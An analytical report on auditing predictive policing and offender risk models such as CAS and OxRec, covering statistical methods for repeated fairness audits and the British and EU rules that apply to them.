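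Chicago's inspector general published a review of the police department's person-based risk models in January 2020, after the department had stopped using them. The review found that the scores were unreliable, access controls were weak, officers had not been properly trained, and the department had no long-term plan for sustaining the models. Nobody was therefore clearly responsible for checking whether scores based on old arrests still meant the same thing a few years later. The findings could help designers of future systems, but they came too late to help the people the models had already scored.

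### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

For ten years, the Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which they developed themselves, to forecast where and when burglaries, robberies and other common crimes were likely. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the police's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government algorithms, the system divided each police team's area into squares 125 metres wide. For each square, it counted recent incidents of a given type in or around the square over a 12-week period, and known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby.

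A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events, turned these counts into a probability. In its simplest form it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,x + c\,z)}}$$

where $x$ is the number of incidents, $z$ is the number of known suspects, and the model learns $a$, $b$ and $c$ from past records. With made-up values of $a = -5$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$, a square with two recent burglaries and one known suspect nearby has a probability of 1.5%. If the police know of six suspects nearby instead of one, the probability rises to 3.9%, although the number of burglaries is the same.

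Counting the suspects who live in an area makes CAS more vulnerable to a feedback loop. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, justice minister Van Weel (2026) told parliament that the data came from crime reports by citizens and businesses. But the police identify suspects partly through their own work. If they patrol one neighbourhood more and therefore identify more burglars who live there, CAS could predict more burglary there even if victims report no more of it.

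Until the end of 2022, CAS also used neighbourhood statistics on income, age, household composition and socio-economic status. These contained no personal data, but they could have led the model to rate poorer neighbourhoods as riskier than others with the same level of recent crime.

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, May 2022) tested nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements. Six of them, including CAS, did not meet every requirement. The audit found that the police did not check CAS for bias, even though it had been in use for more than six years. It did not find that CAS was biased, but it recommended regular bias checks during both the design and the use of algorithms.

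The Court of Audit called the first response from the police, and that of the migration service, particularly worrying because both seemed to conflict with the government's promise to deal with the shortcomings.

The police stopped using the neighbourhood statistics after 2022, although Van Weel did not say that the audit was the reason. Over the system's ten years, they adjusted the algorithm several times, partly in response to concerns from groups such as Amnesty International, which had warned that CAS could absorb and amplify prejudice. By June 2024, the Algorithm Register listed a human-rights impact assessment for CAS, and the police said they reviewed the risks every year. Around autumn 2024, they began a programme of continuing legal, technical and ethical checks on all their algorithms.

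None of these steps is the check that the Court of Audit had asked for. An impact assessment identifies possible problems but doesn't measure whether they have occurred, as a bias audit does. The police could have compared the residents of marked and unmarked squares, then repeated the comparison after removing the neighbourhood statistics to see whether the forecasts had become more even. Even if a model no longer uses income, an auditor needs income data to tell whether poorer areas still receive more attention.

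The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025. The decision became widely known only in February 2026, when the newspaper NRC reported that they had quietly abandoned it. In the Algorithm Register, the police say only that the decision followed one of their regular evaluations. In March, Van Weel said that CAS no longer met current standards, that its exact operational value was unclear, and that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than the benefits justified. He also said that CAS had helped several teams, but that the results of preventive measures were hard to measure.

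So the police closed CAS without having found discrimination. Van Weel said they had received no indication of any, but this is weak evidence because the force had not been checking for it in 2022. Residents would also have had no way of knowing that CAS had marked their street. When asked whether neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background had received more surveillance, Van Weel did not rule it out and acknowledged that the forecasts might have led to closer supervision of some areas.

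### OxRec and its swapped formulas

Inspectors found errors in OxRec, a risk model used by the Dutch probation services, which advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. OxRec estimates a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years and classifies it as low, medium or high. Probation staff used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgement matched its risk category in 78% of cases.

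Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch launch in 2018, they tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands and lowered its scores because it was overestimating reoffending. This test did not cover the software that probation staff would use.

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) identifies three errors in that software, all present since 2018:

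- Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The software therefore estimated too low a risk for prisoners and too high a risk for everyone else.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners.
- The weight for drug problems in the estimate of general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571. This lowered the estimated rate of reoffending among drug users by about 6%.

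The first two errors cancelled each other out for short-term prisoners. The software wrongly treated them as non-prisoners, but because the formulas were swapped, it then applied the correct prisoners' formula. Correcting only the swap would have created a new error for this group, so the programmers would need to retest the software after each repair.

The probation services had also left out two of the model's original variables. They omitted migration background to avoid discriminating directly, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, matching the share of Swedish prisoners with such a background. They lacked data on severe mental illness, so the software calculated everyone's risk as if they had none, and underestimated it for those with such an illness. Eleven of the 13 remaining variables were defined differently from the Swedish ones. For example, volunteering and caring for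 children counted as work in the Netherlands, whereas only paid work counted in the Swedish data.

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors ran the correct and the faulty versions on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers.

| Risk category from the faulty version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

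The resulting 21% is a share of possible combinations, although press coverage treated it as the share of cases that the system got wrong. Real people are not spread evenly across these combinations. If the software records severe mental illness as yes or no, half of the combinations include it. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times in *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have such an illness.

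Fazel said that the Oxford developers had no part in the faulty software and that the inspectors had overstated its effect. In a simulation of 100,000 people, his team found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. This may be consistent with the inspection, which also found an average error of about one percentage point for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, the software underestimated risk by an average of 4.9 points in 75% of combinations and overestimated it by 6.2 points in most of the rest. These errors partly cancel, giving an average underestimate of about two points, although the typical error was about five. The average can therefore be small even when the software errs in opposite directions for prisoners and non-prisoners.

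Nobody has measured whether OxRec discriminates by ethnicity. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The probation services concluded that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure it. Their director later told Dutch television that they had taken the warning very seriously but had enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Even if that evidence shows that the two variables help predict reoffending, they could still disadvantage an ethnic group. The services also said the neighbourhood score changed estimates by only 0 to 2% on average, which weakens the case for keeping it.

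The inspectors told the services' boards about their first findings in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid said in its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that the services would resume using OxRec once they had made all the improvements.

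The government also said that nobody could establish in retrospect whether the errors had changed probation officers' advice, because the officers' judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is probably true, but the services kept data from OxRec's use since 2018, so they may be able to recalculate most past scores and count how many people received the wrong category. They could also compare the corrections across neighbourhoods and income groups.

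### Who found the problems, and how late

In all these cases, someone outside the organisation using the model brought the main problem to light, years after launch.

| System | Who found the problem | Time since launch | Would a scheduled audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol, unequal predictions | Journalists | About 10 years | Yes, from predictions and census data |
| PredPol, few correct predictions in Plainfield | Journalists | 5 years after the predictions | Yes, from predictions and crime reports |
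| PredPol and LASER in Los Angeles | Inspector general | At least 7 years | Yes, it would have exposed the missing data |
| Strategic Subject List in Chicago | Inspector general | Nearly 8 years | Probably, if it tested the scores against outcomes |
| CAS, no bias checks | National audit office | Over 6 years | The audit itself was missing |
| OxRec, software errors | Government inspectors | About 7 years | Yes, if it tested the software |

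Journalists have also investigated other police models. Dutch police stopped using a tool that scored individuals for their risk of violence after a report by Follow the Money, an investigative news outlet, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. A police spokesperson said it was unclear whether officers were still using it. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, by Wilding and Burgess for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, examines the predictive models of Avon and Somerset Police in England. The known cases tend to involve outside investigations partly because a force that finds and fixes its own error may never publish it. CAS, however, was closed after an internal evaluation.

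Regular checks would not have been enough in every case. The police said they reviewed CAS's risks every year, but they published no measurement of whom its forecasts affected. A yearly check of OxRec could also have missed the swap if it looked only at average risk, or at how well the model ranked people within each group, prisoners and non-prisoners. Comparing predicted with recorded reoffending in each group would probably have revealed the swap by about 2020, when the first people assessed had been followed for two years. A programmer could have found it before launch by entering one prisoner's details and comparing the result with the published formula.

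Most of these problems also did not result from changes in crime or recording. OxRec's software was wrong from its first day, and PredPol's predictions could have been unequal from the start. Repeated audits would have been a second chance to catch what the first assessment missed. It is harder to determine whether CAS became more or less fair as burglary, reporting and its own inputs changed. The police would have needed to save each forecast, the model version that produced it, and a record of where officers then went.

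## Statistical methods for auditing the same model repeatedly

An auditor with a complete archive of forecasts can measure a disparity every month, but the result will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. It may also vary because the model, crime or the way crime is recorded has changed, and the auditor cannot tell these causes apart from the monthly figure alone.

### False alarms and missed changes

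At the usual 5% significance level, a model with no disparity fails one test in twenty on average. The chance that it passes twelve independent monthly tests is 0.95¹², or 54%, so it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the auditor runs four independent tests a month, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 91%.

In practice, monthly tests often use overlapping data. If each test uses the latest twelve months of records, consecutive tests share eleven of them. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then lower than the 46% for twelve independent tests at the 5% level, but a false alarm can persist for months and be mistaken for repeated confirmation of bias.

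The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. Each of twelve tests then uses a level of 0.42%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm just under 5%. The cost is that real changes become harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in a single test at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

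$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people per group. The 7.85 combines the 5% level with the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. At the 0.42% level it becomes 13.74.

| Flag rates | People per group, one test at 5% | People per group, each of twelve tests at 0.42% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,200 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 6,720 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 25,800 |

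A force that scores only 1,000 people per group each month has about a 30% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 12%, even without the correction. Most such audits would find no significant gap, so an auditor who reports that result should also report the smallest gap the test was likely to detect.

These figures assume that the model flags each person separately. If a place-based model marks a whole district, its 3,840 residents all get the same result from one decision. Each extra day of forecasts adds less information than the first, because most boxes stay the same from one day to the next.

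### Testing by betting

Auditors can avoid fixing the number of tests in advance. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a bettor who thinks a model is unfair and bets on the audit's results as they arrive. She starts with $1. In each round the auditor draws one person at random from group A and one from group B, and checks whether the model flagged them. Her wealth after round $t$ is

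$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\big[\,1 + \lambda_t\,(Y^A_t - Y^B_t)\,\big]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the model flagged the person and 0 if not, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of her wealth that she stakes on A. A negative $\lambda_t$ is a bet on B. She must choose $\lambda_t$ before she sees the result.

Suppose she always stakes 10% of her wealth on A. Her wealth grows by 10% if the model flags only the person from A, shrinks by 10% if it flags only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same. When the model flags 10% of each group, she wins in 9% of rounds and loses in 9%, so her expected wealth stays at $1.

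The auditor declares the model unfair if her wealth reaches $20. If the model is fair, the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose she stops playing as soon as she has $20. No stopping plan can raise her expected wealth above $1 in a fair game. But if she had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20, her expected wealth would be more than $1, because 5% of $20 is $1 and her wealth cannot fall below zero.

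The 5% limit on the chance of wrongly failing a fair model covers the whole audit, so the auditor may check the results at any time. With an ordinary test, each repeat gives a fair model another chance to fail. Daily checks add no risk here because the limit applies to the highest point the auditor's betting wealth ever reaches.

If the model flags 12% of group A and 10% of group B, a bettor who stakes 10% of her wealth on A needs about 3,000 pairs on average to reach $20. If the rates are 30% and 10%, a bettor who stakes half her wealth needs about 50. In practice she has to learn the best stake as she goes, so she needs more pairs. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the stake according to past results and never lets it exceed half her wealth.

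The betting method was compared with ordinary tests on credit, income and health insurance data. Repeated uncorrected tests occasionally detected bias faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Corrected tests mostly took longer than betting. The correction halved the significance level for each new batch of data, so a 5% test would use a level of 0.0012% on the twelfth batch, and detecting a bias that began then would require very strong evidence.

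### When the data change during the audit

Chugg and colleagues allow the model and the population to change while the audit runs. They define a model as fair if it flags both groups at equal rates at every moment, even if those rates change over time. If offending rises and the model flags 20% of both groups instead of 10%, the bettor still has no advantage and the limit on false alarms holds.

If a gap opens later, the bettor's wealth starts to grow from its level at that point. A bettor who kept staking 10% through 3,000 fair rounds would typically have about 7 cents left, and would need about 5,600 further pairs to detect the gap between 12% and 10%. Adjusting the stake limits this damage, and Chugg and colleagues prove that the detection delay stays of the same order as for a gap present from the start. They give no such guarantee for a gap that closes again. If the disparity switches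 from A to B, as it might with the seasons, a bettor who has learned to back A will lose money at first.

The method can also use data collected unevenly for another purpose. If a district supplies twice its share of the sample, each person from it gets half weight. The auditor has to know the sampling probabilities, at least roughly, and very uneven sampling slows detection. The weights don't correct for unrecorded offences.

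Tests based on betting are better suited to models that score individuals than to models that map districts. A district that a model flags today is likely to be flagged again tomorrow, so a bettor who has seen today's map could profit from that pattern even if the model favoured neither group over a whole year.

An older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, forgets a long clean history. For each period the auditor takes the measured gap $g_t$, subtracts an allowance $k$ and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

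$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - k)$$

With an allowance of 2 percentage points and an alarm level of 5, a steady gap of 4 points triggers the alarm in the third month, when the total excess over the allowance reaches 6. A rule that judged each month alone and tolerated gaps up to 5 points would never trigger it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) draws this contrast between its CUSUM monitor and Amazon's commercial tool, which tests each window of data separately.

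A CUSUM monitor will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so its users choose the alarm level by weighing the average time to a false alarm against the delay in detecting a real change. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies the method to medical risk models, reports both figures and describes its work as only an initial probe. It also warns that fairness can decline while overall performance looks stable. For example, if group A makes up a tenth of the people scored and group B the rest, group A's error rate could double from 10% to 20% while group B's falls from 10% to 8.9%, leaving the overall rate at 10%.

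Some auditors want a running estimate of the disparity instead of an alarm. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build monitors with two kinds of error bound. One holds at all times simultaneously, and the other, which is weaker, holds only at each time taken separately. An auditor who uses the weaker bound and picks out the worst day of the year is quite likely to pick a day when the error exceeded the bound. Neither kind of bound predicts future disparity. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that without assumptions about how the environment changes, a monitor can assess a finite run of decisions but not an endless one.

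### Audits that end without an answer

The betting test can detect a disparity but cannot show that there is none. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) add a second stopping point in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, so an audit can find a violation, find compliance or end without a conclusion. They audited models that predict income, ran each audit 20 times and allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women.

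When the true gap in flag rates was 17 points, every run found the violation, after about 190 people on average. When the gap was 9 points, the average was about 2,350 people, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. The hardest case was a 7.5-point gap in how often the model correctly flagged people with high incomes, and 80% of those runs were inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare this with a fixed test on all 3,362 high earners, which was right every time, but the comparison is unfair to the sequential method because the same 3,362 people defined the right answer.

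An audit that must choose between "pass" and "fail" will often misreport a disparity near the limit. This is a particular problem for error rates, because each is calculated from a smaller sample, either only people who had the predicted outcome or only people who did not.

### Splitting a change into offending and recording

Once an auditor is confident that a change is not chance, its cause matters. Recorded crime $R$ equals true crime $C$ times the recording rate $r$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so for areas A and B

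$$\Delta \ln\frac{R_A}{R_B} \;=\; \Delta \ln\frac{C_A}{C_B} \;+\; \Delta \ln\frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change since the last audit. The first term on the right is the offending part and the second is the recording part. The police database gives only the left side.

The two parts can cancel out, as in this example:

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
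| True crime | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |
| Recording rate | 50% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Recorded crime | 500 | 500 | 495 | 495 |

The offending part is ln(1,100/900), or +0.20, and the recording part is ln(45/55), or −0.20. Monitoring the input data would show a 1% fall in both areas and no difference between them. A model that follows the records would keep splitting patrols equally. But A now has 55% of the true crime, so the ratio of each area's share of patrols to its share of true crime has fallen from 1 to 0.91 in A and risen from 1 to 1.11 in B. Neither retraining the model nor checking it more often against the same records would reveal this.

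If outside evidence shows how much either true crime or the recording rate changed, the auditor can find the other change by subtraction on a log scale. Suppose records in A rise from 500 to 600 while those in B stay level, and a survey suggests that A's recording rate rose from 50% to 55%. True crime in A then rose from 1,000 to about 1,090, so roughly half of the logarithmic change in records came from recording. If the survey's 55% could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, the rise in true crime could be anywhere from 20% down to zero.

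### Outside evidence

A victim survey can also split the recording rate into the share of crimes that victims report and the share of those reports that police record. *Crime is up* (Police Foundation, 2018) explains that the Crime Survey for England and Wales asks victims whether they told the police, so its estimate of reported crimes can be compared with the number recorded. If a survey estimates that there were 1,000 burglaries and victims reported 500, and the police recorded 400, then victims reported half of the burglaries and the police recorded 80% of those reports.

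Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research in Kensington in which the police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Both problems lower the recording rate, but a force should respond to them differently because the officer who writes the report controls only the first. Wu and Frias-Martinez treat them as one problem because local forces almost never supply the information needed to separate them.

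Victim surveys are too small to estimate reporting rates in most police districts, so researchers sometimes use national rates. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, used the American victim survey to estimate how likely each kind of violent crime is to reach the police, given details such as injury, weapon and the victim's age. They then weighted each police record by the inverse of that probability, so an assault with a 40% chance of being reported counts as 2.5 assaults. This corrects for differences in the mix of crimes, but if residents of one district lost trust in the police and reported less, the weights would stay the same and the auditor would mistake the drop in reports for a fall in crime.

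Emergency call logs can help show changes in how officers record crime, since calls are logged before anyone decides whether to record a crime. If a district has 200 burglary calls in both years but its recorded burglaries rise from 140 to 180, officers are probably recording more of them. If calls and records both fall, there may have been fewer burglaries, or people may have reported fewer of them. Hospital admissions for assault do not depend on the police, but they cover only serious injuries, and hospital records may list where the patient lives rather than where the attack happened.

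Another approach uses offences that the police nearly always learn about, such as murder, as a benchmark. *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (Levitt, 1998) compared other recorded crimes with murders in 59 large American cities between 1970 and 1992. If recorded assaults rise relative to murders when a city hires officers, more victims may be reporting, or officers may be recording more. A 10% larger force was associated with about 3% more recorded aggravated assaults per murder but no increase in car thefts per murder, which is consistent with most car owners already reporting thefts for insurance. Combining this with two analyses of victim surveys, Levitt estimated that each additional officer led to about five more reports a year of crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that reporting depends partly on policing, whereas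 a correction for feedback loops would need the two to be independent.

Levitt's comparison works only if the true ratio between the offences stays constant. That ratio changed sharply during Chicago's wave of car thefts in 2022, when recorded car thefts more than doubled while burglaries rose by 14%. An auditor who used car theft as the yardstick would wrongly conclude that the recording rate for burglary had fallen by 44% in a year. Murder is a poor yardstick for a single district because the numbers are small. A district that averages nine murders a year will often have six or twelve by chance.

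A mismatch also does not show which stage has changed. Police Magazine describes a growing gap between homicides and aggravated assaults in New Orleans, where recorded assaults were among the lowest in the nation. The criminologist Rick Rosenfeld saw two real possibilities: residents were reporting fewer assaults, or police had changed how they classified them. Checking the total for all assaults would help test the second, because moving an offence from one assault category to another leaves the total unchanged.

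### Sensitivity to unequal recording

Often no outside evidence is good enough to determine the recording rates. The auditor can then run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation for a range of plausible rates to find which would overturn the conclusion. In the example above, the auditor sees 495 records in each area and patrols split equally between them.

| Recording rate in A | Recording rate in B | A's share of true crime | A's police-to-crime ratio |
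|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 45% | 55% | 55% | 0.91 |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 1.25 |

A low recording rate does not distort this measure if it is equally low everywhere. When districts A and B have equal recorded crime and equal patrols, A's police-to-crime ratio is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r_A/r_B)$, so the auditor needs only the ratio of the two recording rates. If a police-to-crime ratio below 0.95 counts as a problem, A has too few patrols once its recording rate is less than 90% of B's. The auditor can publish that tipping point, and people who know the districts can debate whether recording rates of 45% in A and 50% in B are plausible.

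*Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates* (Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2023) offers free software for this kind of analysis. The user enters a range for the average recording rate and a range for how much that rate varies with some feature of an area. The software divides recorded crime by each combination and repeats the original analysis each time.

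Pina-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on criminal damage in 982 London neighbourhoods. Less damage was recorded where neighbours trusted each other more and were more willing to step in. If the police record only 25% of cases, the estimated effect and the amount of damage both become about four times as large, so the effect in percentage terms is the same. Differences in recording between neighbourhoods matter more. They expect more recording in places with more trust, in which case police data understate the benefit.

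The range also needs to be updated as recording rates change. By their estimate, the national recording rate for criminal damage rose from about 25% in 2011/12 to 45% in 2018/19, which would have raised the recorded figures by 80% even if the actual amount of damage had stayed the same. An auditor who reused the launch-year range in 2019 would have tested the wrong rates.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

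Person-based models have a similar problem, because developers often train and test them on arrests even though the aim is to predict offending. Many researchers have regarded arrests for violence as a fairly unbiased measure, because officers have less discretion over them than over arrests for drug offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this assumption using police records of violent crimes in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. Police had made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender.

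Much of that gap came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of recorded simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and 5% of those with a White offender.

Suppose a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing another assault that the police hear about. Their chances of arrest for it are about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A model trained on arrests would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. If Memphis then doubled its arrest rate, an auditor would see measured risk rise sharply in a mostly Black group of offenders whose behavior had not changed.

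No single correction would suit every offence. For drug crimes, the bias seems to go in the opposite direction. Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested, although surveys suggest that White Americans use and sell drugs at least as often. It is also unsafe to apply one place's arrest rates to another. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), a study of risk scores in Harris County, Texas, used national arrest rates because it had no local ones, and tested how much its results depended on such choices.

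Sensitivity analysis can show how many hidden offenders it would take to change a fairness result. In group B of the earlier arrest example, 80 of the 200 high scorers were among the 800 people without an arrest, a false positive rate of 10%. Now suppose that $h$ more people offended without being arrested. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove that the true rate must lie between

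$$\frac{FP - h}{N - h} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{FP}{N - h}$$

where $FP$ is the number of high scorers without an arrest and $N$ is everyone without one. With 50 hidden offenders the range is 4% to 10.7%, depending on whether they had high or low scores. The false negative rate, 40% by arrests, could be anything from 32% to 52%. The formula assumes that police arrested nobody wrongly.

They applied the same idea to COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS passed a calibration test for Black and White defendants with arrest as the outcome. With reoffending as the outcome, it would have failed if just 20 White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, assuming all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. With a more realistic spread of scores, the number rose to 30.

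In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a score that Fogliato and colleagues built from state sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. Both results assume favourable or unfavourable arrangements of the offenders who escaped arrest, not likely ones, but they show that even slightly unequal policing can make a calibration result unreliable.

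In a repeated audit, changes in arrest practice matter as much as the practice itself. If police arrested half as many people in group B while behaviour and scores stayed the same, 140 of the 200 high scorers would have no arrest. The false positive rate would rise from 10% to 15.6%, even though the model was no worse at predicting who offends.

### Outcomes that arrive late

An auditor can calculate flag rates on the day a model runs, but can calculate error rates only after outcomes are known. For a model that scores the risk of arrest within a year, that means a year of follow-up. Suppose the model flags 200 people as high risk and police will arrest 120 of them over the year, at an even pace. After three months police have arrested 30, and an auditor who counted everyone else as a false alarm would report 170 false alarms instead of 80.

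A fairer early check compares the three-month arrest figure for recently scored people with the three-month figure for people scored at launch. This can still mislead if the timing of arrests changes. If officers clear a backlog of warrants in one district, arrests there will come sooner, and the three-month figure will rise even if the yearly figure stays the same.

The same delay affects audits of place-based models, but it is shorter. A family may discover a burglary only when they return from holiday, and a report may take days to reach the database. If 90% of reports from one district arrive within a week but only 70% from another, a check made after a week will make the second district look safer and more of its forecasts look wrong. The auditor should wait until nearly all reports have arrived, and use the same waiting period in every audit.

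Statistical methods cannot remove the wait for outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points to impossibility theorems that limit what anyone can learn about a model's errors without knowing the outcomes. If a model flags 200 people, the flags look the same whether all of them go on to offend or none do. By the time the outcomes are known, the model may have changed. If its developers retrain it every month, it will have gone through twelve versions before the first has a full year of outcomes.

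## Rules and working practice for ongoing audits

British police forces must keep considering discrimination for as long as they use a model, but the law doesn't specify how often to check for it or which measure to use. The European Union has banned some person-based models and will require monitoring of others from December 2027. In the United States, the rules for local police depend mainly on the city. Each force therefore has to design most of its own audit.

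### Britain's continuing equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live facial recognition. South Wales Police had made an equality assessment in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and never made another. The court ruled that the force had breached the duty both around the two deployments in the case and "on an ongoing basis", as the Law Gazette reported.

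The duty requires a force to take reasonable steps to learn how its software might affect different groups, but not to do the impossible. The claimant did not have to show that the software was biased, and nobody did so.

The judges rejected several defences that a force using crime forecasts might also raise. Officers reviewed every match before acting on it, but officers can make mistakes, and their reviews did not show the force whether the software was biased. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but a force cannot pass its duty on to a supplier. The court also rejected the defence that the force was still trialling the software, because a trial is when a force most needs information about bias.

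South Wales Police also offered statistics from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He reported that 98.5% of the false alerts concerned white people, and he saw no sign of bias. But he did not know the ethnic mix of everyone who had passed the cameras, because the system deleted nearly all of that data. If 99.5% of those people had been white, false alerts would have been about three times as frequent for everyone else as for white people. The court accepted that the missing data could not be recovered, but said the force still needed to test the software for bias.

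The equality duty covers everything a force does, so a force that tested its model at launch and never again could face the same challenge as in *Bridges*, although that judgment does not mention crime forecasts. The judgment sets no limit on disparities. A force that measured a large disparity, considered it seriously and kept the model might still satisfy the equality duty, but it could then face a discrimination claim.

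The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives more specific but non-binding advice in *Ongoing monitoring* (2025). It advises forces to keep testing a tool after adopting it, at intervals that depend on its risks. Forces should appoint a product manager to watch for changes in the data, and set thresholds that trigger a human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the ethics committee. They should also watch for suppliers' upgrades and plan for having to stop using a system.

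The College leaves the measures and thresholds to each force. Forces should apply its advice on retraining carefully, because retraining after a change in reporting can create a disparity. A force should find the cause of a failed check before retraining.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants binding rules for AI. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls the existing law "patchy and confused". The committee's summary of its proposals, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), asks for a dedicated AI Bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and a single independent regulator to monitor harms and punish wrongdoing. The committee also wants to ban some uses outright, possibly including "inappropriate" profiling, which might cover some person-based models. British law has no such bans at present,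 and the committee noted that public bodies already use predictive policing, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

None of this is law. The government had two months to respond but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry into police technology. According to *New inquiry* (2026), the committee is asking what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence, and accepts evidence until 3 February.

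### European bans now, monitoring later

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not ban crime prediction in general. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

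The ban does not cover place-based forecasts or systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the law firm CMS's summary of the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

Systems outside the ban may still count as "high-risk", which brings duties for their makers and users. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement, including scoring people for their risk of offending or becoming a victim. Most lawful person-based models would therefore qualify, but the list does not mention forecasts of places.

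A patrol map might also count as high-risk because the Act covers systems that dispatch emergency services, including the police. The draft guidelines apply this to a forecast only if its makers specifically intend it to decide when or where to send responders. In its examples, the Commission classes a wildfire system that recommends where to send staff as high-risk, but exempts one that gives a commander information for positioning firefighters in advance, because people make the final assessment. A supplier of patrol maps would probably say that its product resembles the exempt system. It is also unclear whether a routine patrol is an emergency response, so a model like PredPol's could fall outside the monitoring duties altogether.

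For systems that do qualify, three duties bear directly on repeated audits:

- Makers of systems that keep learning after launch must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of that part of the Act.
- Police forces must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and "sufficiently representative". This duty is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers users of high-risk systems. A change in who reports crime could breach it without any change to the software.
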